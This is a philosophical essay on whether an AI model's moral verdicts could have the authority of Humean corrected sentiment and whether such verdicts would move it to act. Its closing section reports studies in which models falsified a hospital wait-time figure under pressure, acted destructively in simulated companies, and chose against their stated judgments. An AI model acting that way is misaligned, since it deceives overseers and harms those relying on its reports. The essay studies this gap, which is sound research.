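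Someone could argue that a language model is closer to this judge than any human critic, since it has processed more books than anyone could read and has no friends or rivals among the writers. Good sense is the quality it most plausibly has. For Hume, this means grasping how the parts of a work fit together and how well they serve its purpose. Present models can often do this for a novel or a legal argument, and they can also compare works from many countries and periods.

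Practice is a harder case. Hume says that a beginner's feeling about a work is "obscure and confused", and that experience makes it more exact. A system without feelings can get better at distinguishing works, but it has no feeling to refine, so it could only learn to describe more exactly what an experienced person would feel.

A system with no friends can still be prejudiced. Hume's critic must set aside any friendship or enmity with the author, but must also take up the point of view of the author's intended audience. A critic who judges an ancient speech by the manners of his own country fails the second requirement, and a model trained mainly on recent writing in English may have the same fault. Cheng and colleagues found that models often absolve whichever party to a quarrel is telling the story, so they can be partial without having any attachments.

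Delicacy is the hardest of the five for an unfeeling system. Hume explains it with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume defines delicacy as having organs so fine that nothing escapes them and so exact that they perceive every ingredient.

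A system might detect a slight cruelty in a polite remark, just as a chemical sensor could detect traces of iron and leather. But Hume also requires the judge to feel something. He says a person has no claim to delicacy if small amounts of a quality "affect not the organs with a sensible delight or uneasiness". By this definition, a system without feelings cannot have delicacy of sentiment, however much it notices. It may also miss things that matter, since some of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested did worse than the public at noticing them.

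The story also shows how someone without delicacy can reach the right verdict. Hume imagines a bad critic who feels nothing at a particular beauty or blemish. Another critic shows him a general principle of art, illustrates it with examples that do affect him, and proves it applies to the beauty or blemish he missed. The bad critic then has to admit the fault lies in himself. He has learned the corrected verdict by reasoning, although he still does not feel it.

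A system could follow the same reasoning, but the bad critic accepts the principle because he has felt its effect in other cases, while the system would have to accept it on the evidence of what has pleased people. Finding the key proves that there was iron in the wine, but we know that iron spoils wine only because people dislike the taste.

Hume's judges also do not always agree. Hume allows that a man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without making a mistake at any age. He says we look in vain for a standard to settle such blameless differences. He is much less tolerant about morals. He thinks a reader should overlook the odd customs in an old poem, but that cruelty the poet describes without blame is a real defect. A system that modelled these judges would therefore have to report some differences of temperament as differences rather than invent a single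 answer.

### Ben-Moshe's two stages

Ben-Moshe uses the joint verdict of the critics to repair the general point of view. He requires each spectator to sympathise with at least some of the people in at least some of the circles of the person being judged. This shows the spectators how the person's character affects those people and calms the spectators' own reactions. The spectators then talk and reason together so they can pool what they know and find the biases in their sympathies.

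Suppose three people judge a surgeon. One sympathises with his patients and finds him kind. Another sympathises with the junior doctors he humiliates and finds him cruel. The third sympathises with his family, who hardly see him. Each sees only part of his character, but after comparing reactions they may agree that he is gentle with people who depend on him for help and harsh with those who might make him look incompetent.

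The ideal goal of the conversation is full knowledge of how the surgeon's character affects everyone in all his circles, together with unbiased sympathy. If the spectators reached it, their verdicts would settle whether he was virtuous. Ben-Moshe calls this a modest ideal observer theory. Probably no single person could meet the standard, but it is built from what actual people learn and feel, and people can approach it by talking. Meanwhile, their provisional verdicts are good enough for ordinary purposes.

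Sayre-McCord could object that full knowledge of every circle is also out of reach, so disputes about the ideal verdict would start again. Ben-Moshe has a better answer than Firth does, because his spectators can learn more by asking one another and the people in the surgeon's life. He acknowledges that his account goes beyond Hume's texts. In the Enquiry, Hume describes shared reasoning mainly as a way of settling general standards, while Ben-Moshe also uses it to judge particular people.

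A system without feelings could help the conversation by collecting testimony from people the spectators had not met, pointing out that two of them were relying on the same rumour, or noticing that everyone had ignored the nurses. But it would not have gone through the stage of sympathy, which Ben-Moshe requires of anyone who helps set the standard. It might get the same information in another way, and might even know more than any of the spectators. It still could not contribute an approval of its own, and on his account the spectators' approval makes the standard what it is.

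The system could still do harm in this role. Conversation exposes biases because different spectators have different ones. If all three spectators consulted the same model beforehand, they might bring the same mistake to the discussion, and none of them could notice it.

### How proposals for AI have chosen

Giubilini and Savulescu model their artificial moral advisor on Firth's observer. The advisor is a program that tells users which option best fits their values. Someone who cares about animals might ask it for a restaurant that serves no meat from intensive farms. The program would gather the facts, apply the user's criteria and rank the choices. It could also ask questions to find out what the user values, since few people have a worked-out moral theory.

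The advisor would be dispassionate and consistent, and disinterested unless its user told it otherwise. But a working program has to select the relevant facts, so Giubilini and Savulescu would have it select them according to the user's values. Its advice is therefore conditional, "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", whereas Firth's observer gives the same verdict for everyone. Giubilini and Savulescu would also add some basic limits, perhaps chosen by a group of moral experts, so that the advisor did not, for instance, tell people to steal.

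For Hume, the advisor would mainly lack a common standpoint. Hume asks people to leave their own position, while the advisor starts from each user's principles and corrects mistakes of fact and consistency. Two neighbours with different principles could therefore get opposite advice about the same quarrel. The experts' limits would prevent only the worst advice. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that a later version would lead people towards agreement by suggesting other values or describing what admirable people had done in similar situations. They also expect that users would sometimes reconsider their principles when advice strikes them as wrong.

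They think the advisor could serve some functions of emotions better than emotions do. Disgust, for example, can draw attention to a moral problem, but it can also make people condemn harmless behaviour. The advisor could point out the problem without the prejudice. However, they concede that if believing something to be wrong is a matter of disapproving of it, as Hume thought, the advisor cannot replace that disapproval, and the user would have to supply it.

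A later proposal, *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, also draws on ideal observer theory, but aims to correct human moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias. Its test case is deciding which patients should receive donated kidneys. It combines top-down methods, in which designers give a program moral principles, with bottom-up methods, in which the program learns from examples. The proposal is closer to Hume's correction because it begins with judgments people have made and removes sources of error. But people also disagree for other reasons, so correcting these errors may leave Hume's blameless differences in place.

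Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, uses a more human model. Smith held that we judge our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would feel about it. We form this spectator from the attitudes of the people around us, so it may share their prejudices, and it cannot know more than we do. Tomczak suggests that an AI trained on the experience of many societies could supplement this imagined spectator. He warns that an AI trained only on our own society's views might amplify our faults, and he leaves responsibility for the final judgment with people.

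Tomczak describes the AI as a "dispassionate" layer of assessment, but also says that a spectator must understand emotions because true sympathy requires it. A system might understand emotions well enough to predict what Smith's spectator would feel, but it would have sympathy in Hume's sense only if it also came to share the feeling. Training on many societies also differs from taking up the viewpoint of a particular person's circle, since an average of the world's opinions about political murder might leave out the people around Brutus.

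A system modelled on ordinary people in Hume's sense would predict what they would conclude after sympathising with everyone concerned and discussing the case. Researchers could test this by giving several groups detailed accounts of a stranger's life from his family, colleagues and rivals, letting each group talk until its members had nothing more to add, and comparing the groups' verdicts with the one the system had predicted. If the groups reached very different verdicts, there would be no single verdict for the system to match.

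## What gives the corrected sentiment its authority, and would a model's verdict share it?

If the groups did agree and a model always predicted their verdict, anyone could learn from the model how a character looks from the general point of view. But Hume gives the corrected sentiment authority as well as accuracy. He writes that sympathy with the people around a person is much weaker than concern for ourselves or our friends, yet people say it has "an equal authority over our reason" (T 3.3.1.18). Whether a model's verdict could share this authority depends on where the authority comes from.

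This "reason" is a calm passion, and at T 3.3.1.30 Hume explains how a faint sympathy can counterbalance a strong interest. Other people's interests affect us less than our own, but they are "more constant and universal". A shopkeeper's anger at a rival may be fierce this week and gone by next month, and nobody else in town shares it. Her sympathy with the rival's customers is fainter, but it returns whenever she thinks about them, and her neighbours feel it too.

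That explains why the calmer feeling sometimes wins, but saying it has authority means it ought to win. Hume's writings suggest three reasons for this. The calmer feeling lets people agree and talk to one another, it survives our reflection, and it is our own response, which is part of what makes the verdict correct.

### Agreement

Hume's stated reason for the general point of view is that people need it to converse. If that is the reason, a common standard of character has the same kind of authority as a common system of weights. Anyone who wants others to understand and accept what they say has a reason to use the common standard.

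An accurate model's verdict would have this full authority. Two merchants can settle a dispute with a set of scales, even though the scales feel nothing. Current models fall short because their verdicts change with who tells the story and which product delivers the answer. Developers could in principle fix these faults without giving a model any feelings.

Agreement alone does not justify a standard. Imagine a village that ranked people's characters by order of birth. The ranking would never change, everyone could apply it, and no two villagers would contradict each other. We would still not think the eldest villager deserved the most praise. The need to agree explains why people want a common standard, but not why they should prefer one that depends on sympathy.

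*The General Point of View* (Korsgaard, 2008) makes a more basic objection. Hume says that we take up the general point of view to avoid contradictions in our moral judgments. But on his own theory we make no moral judgments until we have taken it up, so there are none yet that could contradict each other. Korsgaard proposes that we take it up to see people as agents with characters, and so as possible objects of love. She reads approval as a calm love of character, which sets a standard for other kinds of love. For example, a man may seem to his neighbour just a source of noise on some days and of help on others. When the neighbour considers how the man treats everyone he deals with, the man's actions begin to look like the work of one lasting character, which someone could love or hate.

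If Korsgaard is right, the general point of view serves partly to make a person a possible object of our love. An accurate model could trace a man's actions to his character and predict who would love him for it. But if the model could not love anyone, its view of him would not serve that purpose.

### Surviving reflection

A person can know exactly what morality requires and still wonder whether to accept those requirements. In her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard calls this the normative question and warns against confusing it with the question of whether a moral word applies. Suppose a clerk finds that her employer has overpaid her. She knows that keeping the money would be dishonest, but asks why she should be honest. An accurate model could confirm that it would be dishonest, but that would not answer her question, however confidently the model repeated it.

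On Korsgaard's reading, Hume answers the clerk by asking whether people who understand where morality comes from are still glad to have it govern them. She calls this method reflective endorsement. In the Enquiry, Hume applies it from the standpoint of self-interest. He argues that qualities useful or agreeable to ourselves contribute to our happiness, and that those agreeable to others make people like us. Benevolence is also pleasant to feel, and satisfying it pleases us as much as satisfying any other desire.

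The hardest case for this argument is Hume's "sensible knave", who keeps the rules of justice except when he can profit by breaking them without weakening the whole system. Hume admits that it is hard to find an argument that would convince him. Korsgaard thinks Hume's theory of sympathy supplies part of one. We catch other people's feelings, so unless the knave is very hardened, he will think less of himself even at the thought that others would despise him if they knew of his cheating. He therefore gives up pleasures that an honest person has.

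The Treatise contains a stricter test, which Korsgaard calls reflexivity. A faculty that produces verdicts must reach a favourable one when it examines itself. She argues that, for Hume, the understanding fails this test because the longer we reason about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less confidence we have in it. The moral sense passes, since Hume writes in *Conclusion of this book* (T 3.3.6.3) that it gains "new force" when it reflects on its own origin and approves of what it finds. He thinks this gives his theory an advantage over those that treat the moral sense as an original instinct. If the moral sense comes from a sympathy that extends to all mankind, we can approve of its source as well as of virtue itself.

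Annette Baier gave reflection a similar role in her 1991 book *A Progress of Sentiments*. According to Ben-Moshe, she takes the endorsement of our moral sentiments to be Hume's test of the perfection of both morality and practical reason.

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, argues that a moral sense could fail to approve of itself. People might approve of various traits from the general point of view, then notice a pattern in their approvals and disapprove of it by the same standard. For instance, they might find that they always rate charming people above honest ones, and disapprove of being so easily charmed. Even if they did approve of their approvals, someone could ask whether that second approval deserves approval, and so on without end. Sayre-McCord thinks that Hume requires a standard to pass only the first of these tests, but that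 a good standard should pass every further one anyone applies.

Ben-Moshe doubts that surviving reflection gives a standard much authority. Hume mentions this test near the end of the Treatise and makes very little of it. Reflection may also be biased. For example, a landowner who despises foreigners may reflect on his judgments of them and feel quite satisfied.

Korsgaard's answer draws on Francis Hutcheson, an older contemporary of Hume. Hutcheson argued that we can assess the moral sense only from some point of view we have, such as self-interest, benevolence or the moral sense itself. Nobody can step outside all of them and still ask whether something is good. This is a good reply to a critic who demands a proof from outside human nature, but a weaker one to Ben-Moshe, because other people can recognise the landowner's bias as a fault from within human nature.

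A model could respond to the test by generating a statement that its way of judging is good, but developers could train it to generate the opposite just as fluently. Hume also holds that the moral sense gains force by approving of itself, because that approval is another feeling of the same kind. A system without feelings would have no sentiment to strengthen.

People could instead apply the test to the model. Hume expects them to be pleased when they trace their own approval to its source and find sympathy. If they traced a model's verdict the same way, they would find a vast record of human praise and blame, a procedure for predicting text, and a company's choices about which answers to reward. They might approve of the human record but distrust the company's choices.

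When he discusses Adam Smith, Sayre-McCord describes another version of the test, which is whether an impartial spectator would approve of our relying on the standard. A model could do well on this version. Impartial people might approve of consulting it when, for example, two divorcing parents are each too angry to judge the other fairly. But the model's authority would then depend on the approval of those impartial people, which they could withdraw.

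### Constitutive and evidential authority

The remaining source of authority is the idea that approval helps to make a character virtuous. Kelly (2004), in *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy*, reads Hume as holding that our approval of a trait makes it a virtue and our disapproval makes it a vice. In Sayre-McCord's comparison with colour, how things look in normal light sets the standard. We did not choose normal light by checking it against some other test of which things were blue.

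On this view, approval from the general point of view has constitutive authority, because it helps make the verdict correct. A response that is only a reliable sign of the correct verdict has evidential authority. The same response can have constitutive authority on one question and evidential authority on another, as the heat of a swimming bath illustrates.

Suppose the staff of a public bath want the water to be comfortable. They try several temperatures, each with 100 bathers, and find that 95 are comfortable at 30 degrees and only 10 at 20 degrees. From then on they rely on a thermometer. It is usually a better guide than any single bather, who may have a fever or have just come in from the snow. If a man from the snow complains that water at 30 degrees is scalding, the staff can reasonably tell him to wait a few minutes.

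Now suppose that one winter most of the bathers shiver at 30 degrees, although they are healthy and have been in the water for a while. The staff cannot point to the thermometer to tell them they are comfortable. The bathers' feelings determine what is comfortable, so the staff must choose a new temperature. If the question were how hot the water is, the bathers would have only evidential authority, and a good thermometer could show that all 100 were wrong.

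If virtue is like comfort, an accurate model is like a thermometer. It can show one person, or a whole angry family, that they have judged someone unfairly, but not that everyone would be wrong about a character even after correcting for distance and interest and learning the facts. If people's corrected responses changed, the model would need retraining to stay accurate.

If virtue is like temperature, human sympathy is just one way of detecting it, and a model that detected it more accurately would have everything that matters to the verdict. Ben-Moshe assumes the constitutive reading of the general point of view without defending it, and notes that not everyone accepts it. Reed questions whether the general point of view constitutes the standard of virtue, and Peter Railton finds in Hume's essay on taste a theory that treats aesthetic value as real. Both sides can quote Hume. He says that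 beauty and deformity "belong entirely to the sentiment", but also that certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce particular feelings. The first remark is the more direct statement about what beauty is. The second is compatible with it, since water at 30 degrees is also naturally fitted to make people comfortable, even though comfort is a feeling.

Agreement between a model and human judges would not help to decide between these readings. Korsgaard, explaining Bernard Williams's view of science, imagines a visitor from Jupiter who hears colours instead of seeing them, and who says that the sky hums when we call it blue. If both descriptions turn out to imply the same wavelength of light, we have some reason to think that both senses give us information about the world. A model without sympathy that agreed with us about Brutus would not offer similar confirmation, because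 it learned about Brutus from what people wrote, whereas the visitor listened to the sky herself.

### The argument from what the speaker would feel

The constitutive reading supports the strongest argument against giving a model's verdict the authority of a person's:

1. A verdict about a character is correct because of what people would feel about it from the general point of view.
2. When a person says that Brutus deserves more praise than the servant, the claim rests on what that person would feel if Brutus were as near as the servant.
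3. That person's response is one of the responses that make the verdict correct.
4. When a model says the same thing, its claim rests on what people would feel, since the model would feel nothing at any distance.
5. Therefore, the person helps to set the standard, and the model only reports it.

Similarly, a foreign pollster may predict an election result better than any voter can, but only the voters' choices determine it, even though a single vote hardly ever changes the outcome.

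The second premise overstates how independent most human judges are. Someone who admires Brutus today has probably read Plutarch or Shakespeare, and relies heavily on what other people felt about him. According to Ben-Moshe, Taylor goes further and reads the Treatise as saying that the responses of the people in Brutus's circle, rather than the spectators' responses, set the standard. A modern reader would then be reporting a standard that others had set, just as the model does.

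Ben-Moshe rejects this reading, and Hume does say that moral distinctions depend on a feeling that arises in those who survey the character. Even if Taylor is right, the reader belongs to the circles of her family, friends and colleagues in a way that a system nobody could please or hurt would not, because her pleasure or pain helps to settle whether their characters are good.

The fourth premise assumes that nothing in the model functions as approval. If researchers found such a state, a defender of the functional reading of Hume's passions could deny the premise. But the defender would also have to show that the model's response counted towards the standard. Hume's standard depends on what human beings would feel, and people might reasonably keep it unchanged even if a new kind of creature felt differently.

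### When feelings lag behind the verdict

The best reply to the argument comes from Hume. He allows people to speak from the general point of view even when their feelings do not match what they say. The woman who reads about a poisoning in ancient Rome can call the murderer as wicked as the poisoner in the next street, although he hardly disturbs her. Her verdict does not seem to have less authority for that. If it has no less, present feeling cannot be what gives a verdict its authority. She does know how the Roman crime would affect people if it were near, and an accurate model could have that knowledge too.

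Chamberlain would reject this reply's starting point, since he denies that moral sentiments lag behind at all. But his view fits the Treatise poorly, so the reply stands as an interpretation of that book.

A defender of the argument can answer that authority comes from the disposition to feel. Sayre-McCord describes a similar case from Adam Smith. A man in a serious mood may hear a joke and think that the company is right to laugh, although he doesn't laugh himself. Smith explains that the man approves because he sees that he would share their amusement if he gave the joke his full attention. Likewise, the woman would feel horror at the Roman poisoner if he lived nearby. Her disposition to feel it is part of the standard even when nothing triggers it. A model without feelings lacks this disposition because it would not feel amusement or horror under any conditions.

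This answer shifts attention from what a judge feels to what she could feel. We can test this by imagining a retired magistrate who has spent forty years judging people's characters with sympathy and care. A stroke then destroys her capacity to feel approval and disapproval. She remembers every case, reasons as well as before and still says that Brutus deserves more praise than the servant. But she would no longer feel more for Brutus if he were near.

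Something close to this happens to some people with damage to the lower middle part of the brain's frontal lobes. *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy Due to Ventromedial Frontal Damage* (Saver and Damasio, 1991) describes a man known as EVR, whose personal and working life fell apart after surgeons removed a brain tumour. He matched or outperformed other people on tests of social knowledge and moral reasoning. Patients with such damage often react weakly to disturbing pictures, but they do not lose all feeling, so they only roughly resemble the magistrate.

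Their verdicts do not always stay the same. Koenigs and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements*, gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage in this region. The patients answered most kinds of dilemma as other people did, but they were more willing to approve of directly harming someone to save a larger number, for example when a parent must smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group of people. The result suggests that a judge who has lost some of the usual feelings may still give the usual verdicts in ordinary cases but depart from them in the hardest ones, though it does not show that the other people were right about the baby.

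If authority requires the judge to have the disposition now, the magistrate's verdict on Brutus lost some of its authority on the day of her stroke, although she still knows everything she knew before. This sounds harsh, but it is easier to accept given Hume's claim in his essay on taste that every creature has a sound and a defective state, and that only the sound state can give us a true standard of taste. A painter who loses his colour vision may still know that ripe tomatoes are red, and we would believe him if he said so, but we would not ask him to help decide where red ends and orange begins.

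The magistrate is in the same position. Her verdict on Brutus is still true and well supported, and people would be foolish to ignore it. But she can no longer help set the standard for a new case, where she would have to work out what others would feel.

The reply about lagging feelings therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but the argument's conclusion is narrower than it first seemed. It applies to any judge without the disposition, human or artificial, and it concerns who sets the standard rather than whose verdict is true. The magistrate also has an advantage over a model that has never felt anything. On Cohon's reading, a moral belief copies an idea, which the magistrate gets from her own past approval. She can also remember how Brutus once seemed to her, though she can no longer check the memory against a fresh response.

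A highly reliable model would be weakest where human responses are still unsettled. Suppose people begin to leave artificial copies of themselves to comfort their families, and some find the practice considerate while others find it vain. If nobody has yet considered such people from the general point of view, the model can only forecast the verdict. When people do consider them, their responses will settle the matter, even if those responses differ from the model's forecast. This weakness hardly matters in familiar cases, where the model could be right more often than almost anyone, and it would be a mistake to dismiss its verdict only because it feels nothing.

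### Taking a verdict on trust

People should perhaps hesitate to rely on even a reliable source of moral verdicts. Philosophers have long debated this about human advisers, under the name of moral testimony. Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, describes a woman who has always enjoyed eating meat and begins to suspect that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people find this odd, although nobody would object if she asked the friend for directions.

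Hills explains that the woman may know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. For Hills, moral understanding includes the ability to explain a verdict and to reach the right one in similar cases, and a person usually cannot gain these abilities just by accepting what someone else says.

Other philosophers think refusing to defer can be a fault. Karen Jones (1999), in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*, describes Peter, who lives in a cooperative house and does not want to share it with sexists. He is bad at recognising them and the women in the house are good at it, so Jones thinks he should accept their judgment of a new applicant even before he can see what they see. David Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, stresses the risk to others. If a friend is more reliable than you about whether a war is just, relying on your own opinion makes you more likely to support an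 unjust one.

Guy Fletcher's *Moral Testimony* (2016) offers an explanation that suits Hume's theory particularly well. Moral judgments normally come with sentiments, and it is hard to acquire a sentiment because somebody has told you to. If a friend says that a headteacher is cruel, you may believe it and feel very little. If the friend describes how the headteacher mocked a boy for his stammer, you are likely to disapprove of her yourself.

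The same difference applies to advice from a model. A user who accepts only the model's verdict gets a belief about what people would approve of. But if the model accurately describes how the headteacher treats her pupils, staff and their families, the user can sympathise with them and reach a verdict from the general point of view. The model would then have supplied evidence for the user's own response, which, on the constitutive reading, helps to set the standard.

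*Artificial Moral Experts* (Rodríguez-López and Rueda 2023) defends relying on AI for moral advice. It argues that the usual objections to the existence of human moral experts fail, that people have ethical reasons to ask for moral advice, and that some AI systems could qualify as experts too. Jones's and Enoch's arguments would extend to such a system if it were more reliable than its users. By their reasoning, Peter should listen to whatever identifies sexists well, whether or not it resents them.

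People already take moral advice from models. *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT gave conflicting advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced participants even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its effect on them. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how convincing the advice is, so they cannot show that it has even evidential authority.

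Widespread reliance on a model could also weaken the evidence that it is accurate. The bath's thermometer is useful because the staff decided which temperature counts as comfortable by asking people who had not looked at it. If bathers started reading the thermometer before deciding how they felt, their answers would confirm the chosen temperature even if it no longer suited them. Researchers checking a model against human verdicts would likewise need people who had judged without consulting it.

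Advice from a person can also involve a commitment. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran (2005) argues that someone who tells you something assures you that it is true and takes responsibility for its truth. If a friend falsely tells you that a colleague is dishonest, you can blame the friend for the harm that follows. Whether a model could take on such responsibility depends on whether people could hold it to account.

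### Semler on mechanics, commanders and jurors

Semler takes up this question in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, and summarises her answer in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (Semler, October 2025). She imagines AI systems that lack conscious experience but meet every other standard condition for moral agency. She thinks existing systems are not moral agents. In the thesis she also assumes that her imagined agents are as competent as people, both morally and at the task in question, so any reason to prefer a human must come from something other than accuracy.

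Semler identifies two differences between these agents and humans, one in emotion and one in moral status. Humans feel emotions, while the artificial agents have at most the cognitive side of emotions, such as knowing that breaking a promise will hurt someone and treating this as a reason to keep it. The agents can also wrong us, but we cannot wrong them if, as Semler assumes, consciousness is necessary for having interests and rights.

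These differences do not matter for every decision. A mechanic has to decide whether to repair one customer's car early because she is hurrying home to a sick cat. Semler thinks an artificial mechanic would do just as well, because the customer needs only a working car and a fair hearing. The differences do matter when a military commander decides whether to send a soldier on a dangerous mission. The two need to trust each other, and we expect the commander to feel the weight of the decision and to feel bad if it was wrong.

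Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that even a corporation can have something like guilt, by accepting that it did wrong, making amends and changing the practices that caused the harm. Semler accepts that an artificial agent could do all this and be morally responsible. But when a company spills oil, she says, people also want someone to feel bad about it, which neither a corporation nor an unfeeling machine can do.

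The juror is the closest of Semler's examples to Hume's judge, since a juror must set aside private interest and reach a verdict about someone else. Semler argues that artificial agents should not serve on juries, even though their lack of sympathy for the defendant might seem to make them more impartial. In her view, jurors should be the defendant's equals in the moral community and able to participate fully in its practices of blame. She adds an argument from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think that some decisions should come only from people who could themselves be subject to a similar one.

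Semler's argument is about who may properly deliver a verdict that everyone agrees is correct, while the argument from what the speaker would feel is about what makes a verdict correct. A follower of Hume could accept Semler's argument while believing that virtue is as independent of our feelings as temperature is. Someone could also hold that only human responses set the standard of virtue, and still let a machine apply that standard when a customer needs her car.

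The magistrate who lost her capacity for approval helps to separate Semler's two asymmetries. If jurors must be able to feel blame, she should no longer serve. But she still has interests and rights, and could one day be put on trial herself. If we would let her stay on the jury, we must care more about jurors' equal standing than about their capacity to feel blame.

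## Would a verdict that its author does not feel move anyone to act?

A verdict can be correct without changing what anyone does. Hume thinks moral judgments do influence conduct, and he takes this as evidence that they come from feeling. If he is right, a system that reaches its verdicts by reasoning alone has no motive to act on them. Someone who hears the verdict might still act on it, but only because of their own feeling.

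### What "alone" means in Hume's argument

Hume's argument rests on the premises that morality influences what people do and that reason alone never does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument seems to work only if moral judgments can also move people without the help of a further passion. The clerk whose employer has overpaid her judges that keeping the money would be dishonest, and she returns it. Perhaps the judgment moved her only because she also wanted to be honest. But reasoning can also influence conduct with the help of a desire, as the merchant's arithmetic does. Hume would have to show that the clerk's judgment needed no such help, and he offers no argument for this.

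"Alone" is also unclear in the second premise. Hume may mean that the activity of reasoning moves nobody, or that the beliefs people reach by reasoning do not move them either. He seems to need the second, stronger claim, yet he allows elsewhere that a belief about future pain can cause a passion. If the clerk works out that an audit is coming, that conclusion may be enough to frighten her into returning the money. On Hume's own theory of causation, only experience can show what a belief causes.

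Some commentators avoid the difficulty by taking both premises to be about activities. "Reason" then means comparing ideas, and "morals" means telling virtue from vice. On this reading, Hume shows only that these are different activities. An AI system could still believe that someone is virtuous, although it would not have discovered this the way people first do.

Hume explains how approval leads to action. At T 3.3.1.31 he says that moral sentiments produce love or hatred, and that love brings a desire to make the loved person happy. A judge who approves of a generous neighbour will therefore tend to wish her well and may help her. An AI that states the same verdict without feeling approval lacks the first step in this sequence.

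### Verdicts that stop at the imagination

Hume's account of how people correct their sentiments makes his first premise harder to defend. He admits that people's passions often fail to follow their corrected judgments, because a sentiment can influence taste without touching the heart (T 3.3.1.23). A visitor who dislikes a badly planned house may still refuse to pay towards rebuilding it.

Hume gives two more examples. A building that looks ready to collapse displeases us even when we know it is solid, but this mild fear differs from the fear of standing under a wall we believe is unsafe. People can also find an enemy's fortifications beautiful for their strength while wishing them destroyed. Similarly, a reader may sincerely rank Brutus above the servant but be far more willing to lend the servant money.

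Hume thinks corrected sentiments can influence action, since he says at T 3.3.1.30 that other people's interests counterbalance our own "even in practice". The two passages are consistent if a corrected sentiment usually gives people some motive, but often one too weak to prevail. So a judge who fails to act on a verdict may still feel something, and a language model's failure to act on its verdict doesn't by itself show that it differs from us. To compare people with language models, we have to look at how verdicts and choices are connected in each.

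### Do models' choices follow their verdicts?

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' actions differ much more from their moral judgments when they work as autonomous agents. Models that do well on tests of moral judgment have acted destructively in simulated companies when their goals conflicted.

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the values that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated with the values their choices favoured. They asked the models 1,200 questions about which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. They then posed 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been falsifying its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping dying patients.

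The models ranked 16 values differently in their answers than in their choices. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, so what the models said they valued poorly predicted what they chose. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their answers but first in their choices.

Part of this gap comes from how researchers ask the questions. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models and let them answer that two values were equal or that it depended. When the models had this option for the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation between stated rankings and choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A forced choice between truthfulness and privacy, with no case in view, may therefore reveal little about a model's priorities. When the models could also decline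 to choose in the dilemmas, many usually did, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. Including a model's stated ranking in its instructions did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and made the match worse for the Claude models.

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) posed the same case twice instead of using abstract rankings. In one of 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office. The average emergency room wait was 38 minutes, but the hospital will get a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. One prompt asked which option was right for Dana. A separate prompt began "You are Dana" and asked for a choice. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should record 38 minutes, but when told it was Dana, it recorded 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

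In one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, this model usually took an action it had judged wrong. It did so less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure, for example by leaving out the bonus and the threat to Dana's job. The gap depended on the second stage of training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had it, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same starting network, showed no detectable gap.

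The models could reason before judging, but when acting they could reply only with a single letter. People also tend to act less well in haste. When Reblitz-Richardson had the two models with a gap between judgment and action reason about the stakes before acting, their choices moved towards their judgments. This looks like Hume's calm passion, which gains influence when someone takes a more distant view.

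The likeness is less convincing given other scenarios, in which following a written rule about getting approval would harm someone who was absent. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule, with no detectable weakening of the effect, while in Llama the effect shrank to about a seventh of its size. If reflection had worked by arousing sympathy, the harm to the absent person should have counted against the rule.

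### A calm passion or an outward resemblance

Developers can evidently train a model whose choices match its verdicts, at least in tests like these. People know their calm passions mainly by their effects, but similar effects do not establish that the trained disposition is a calm passion too, because two judges can behave alike for different reasons.

On Hume's account, the clerk's uneasiness at dishonesty both produces her verdict and makes her reluctant to keep the money. A colleague might call dishonesty wrong because she learned to say so at school, and return overpayments because the payroll office always notices them. Her words and conduct agree but don't depend on each other, so if the payroll office stopped checking, she might keep the money and still condemn dishonesty.

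In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between judgment and action inside three open models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral. They presented each scenario either as a request to allow or block an action, or as a choice of what to do next. The models sometimes judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it when choosing what to do. A detector trained on the models' activity during judgment could still find the information that the action broke the rules while they were choosing.

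The researchers then altered this activity. Changes that pushed the models' judgments strongly towards "block" shifted their preferences among actions by only 1.0 to 3.6 per cent as much as changes designed to affect those preferences directly. In the Mistral model, altering the state behind the judgment hardly affected the later action as long as the written verdict stayed the same, but it had a large effect when the verdict changed from "allow" to "block". The model seems to have relied more on the written verdict than on the state that produced it, which is more like following an instruction than acting from a sentiment.

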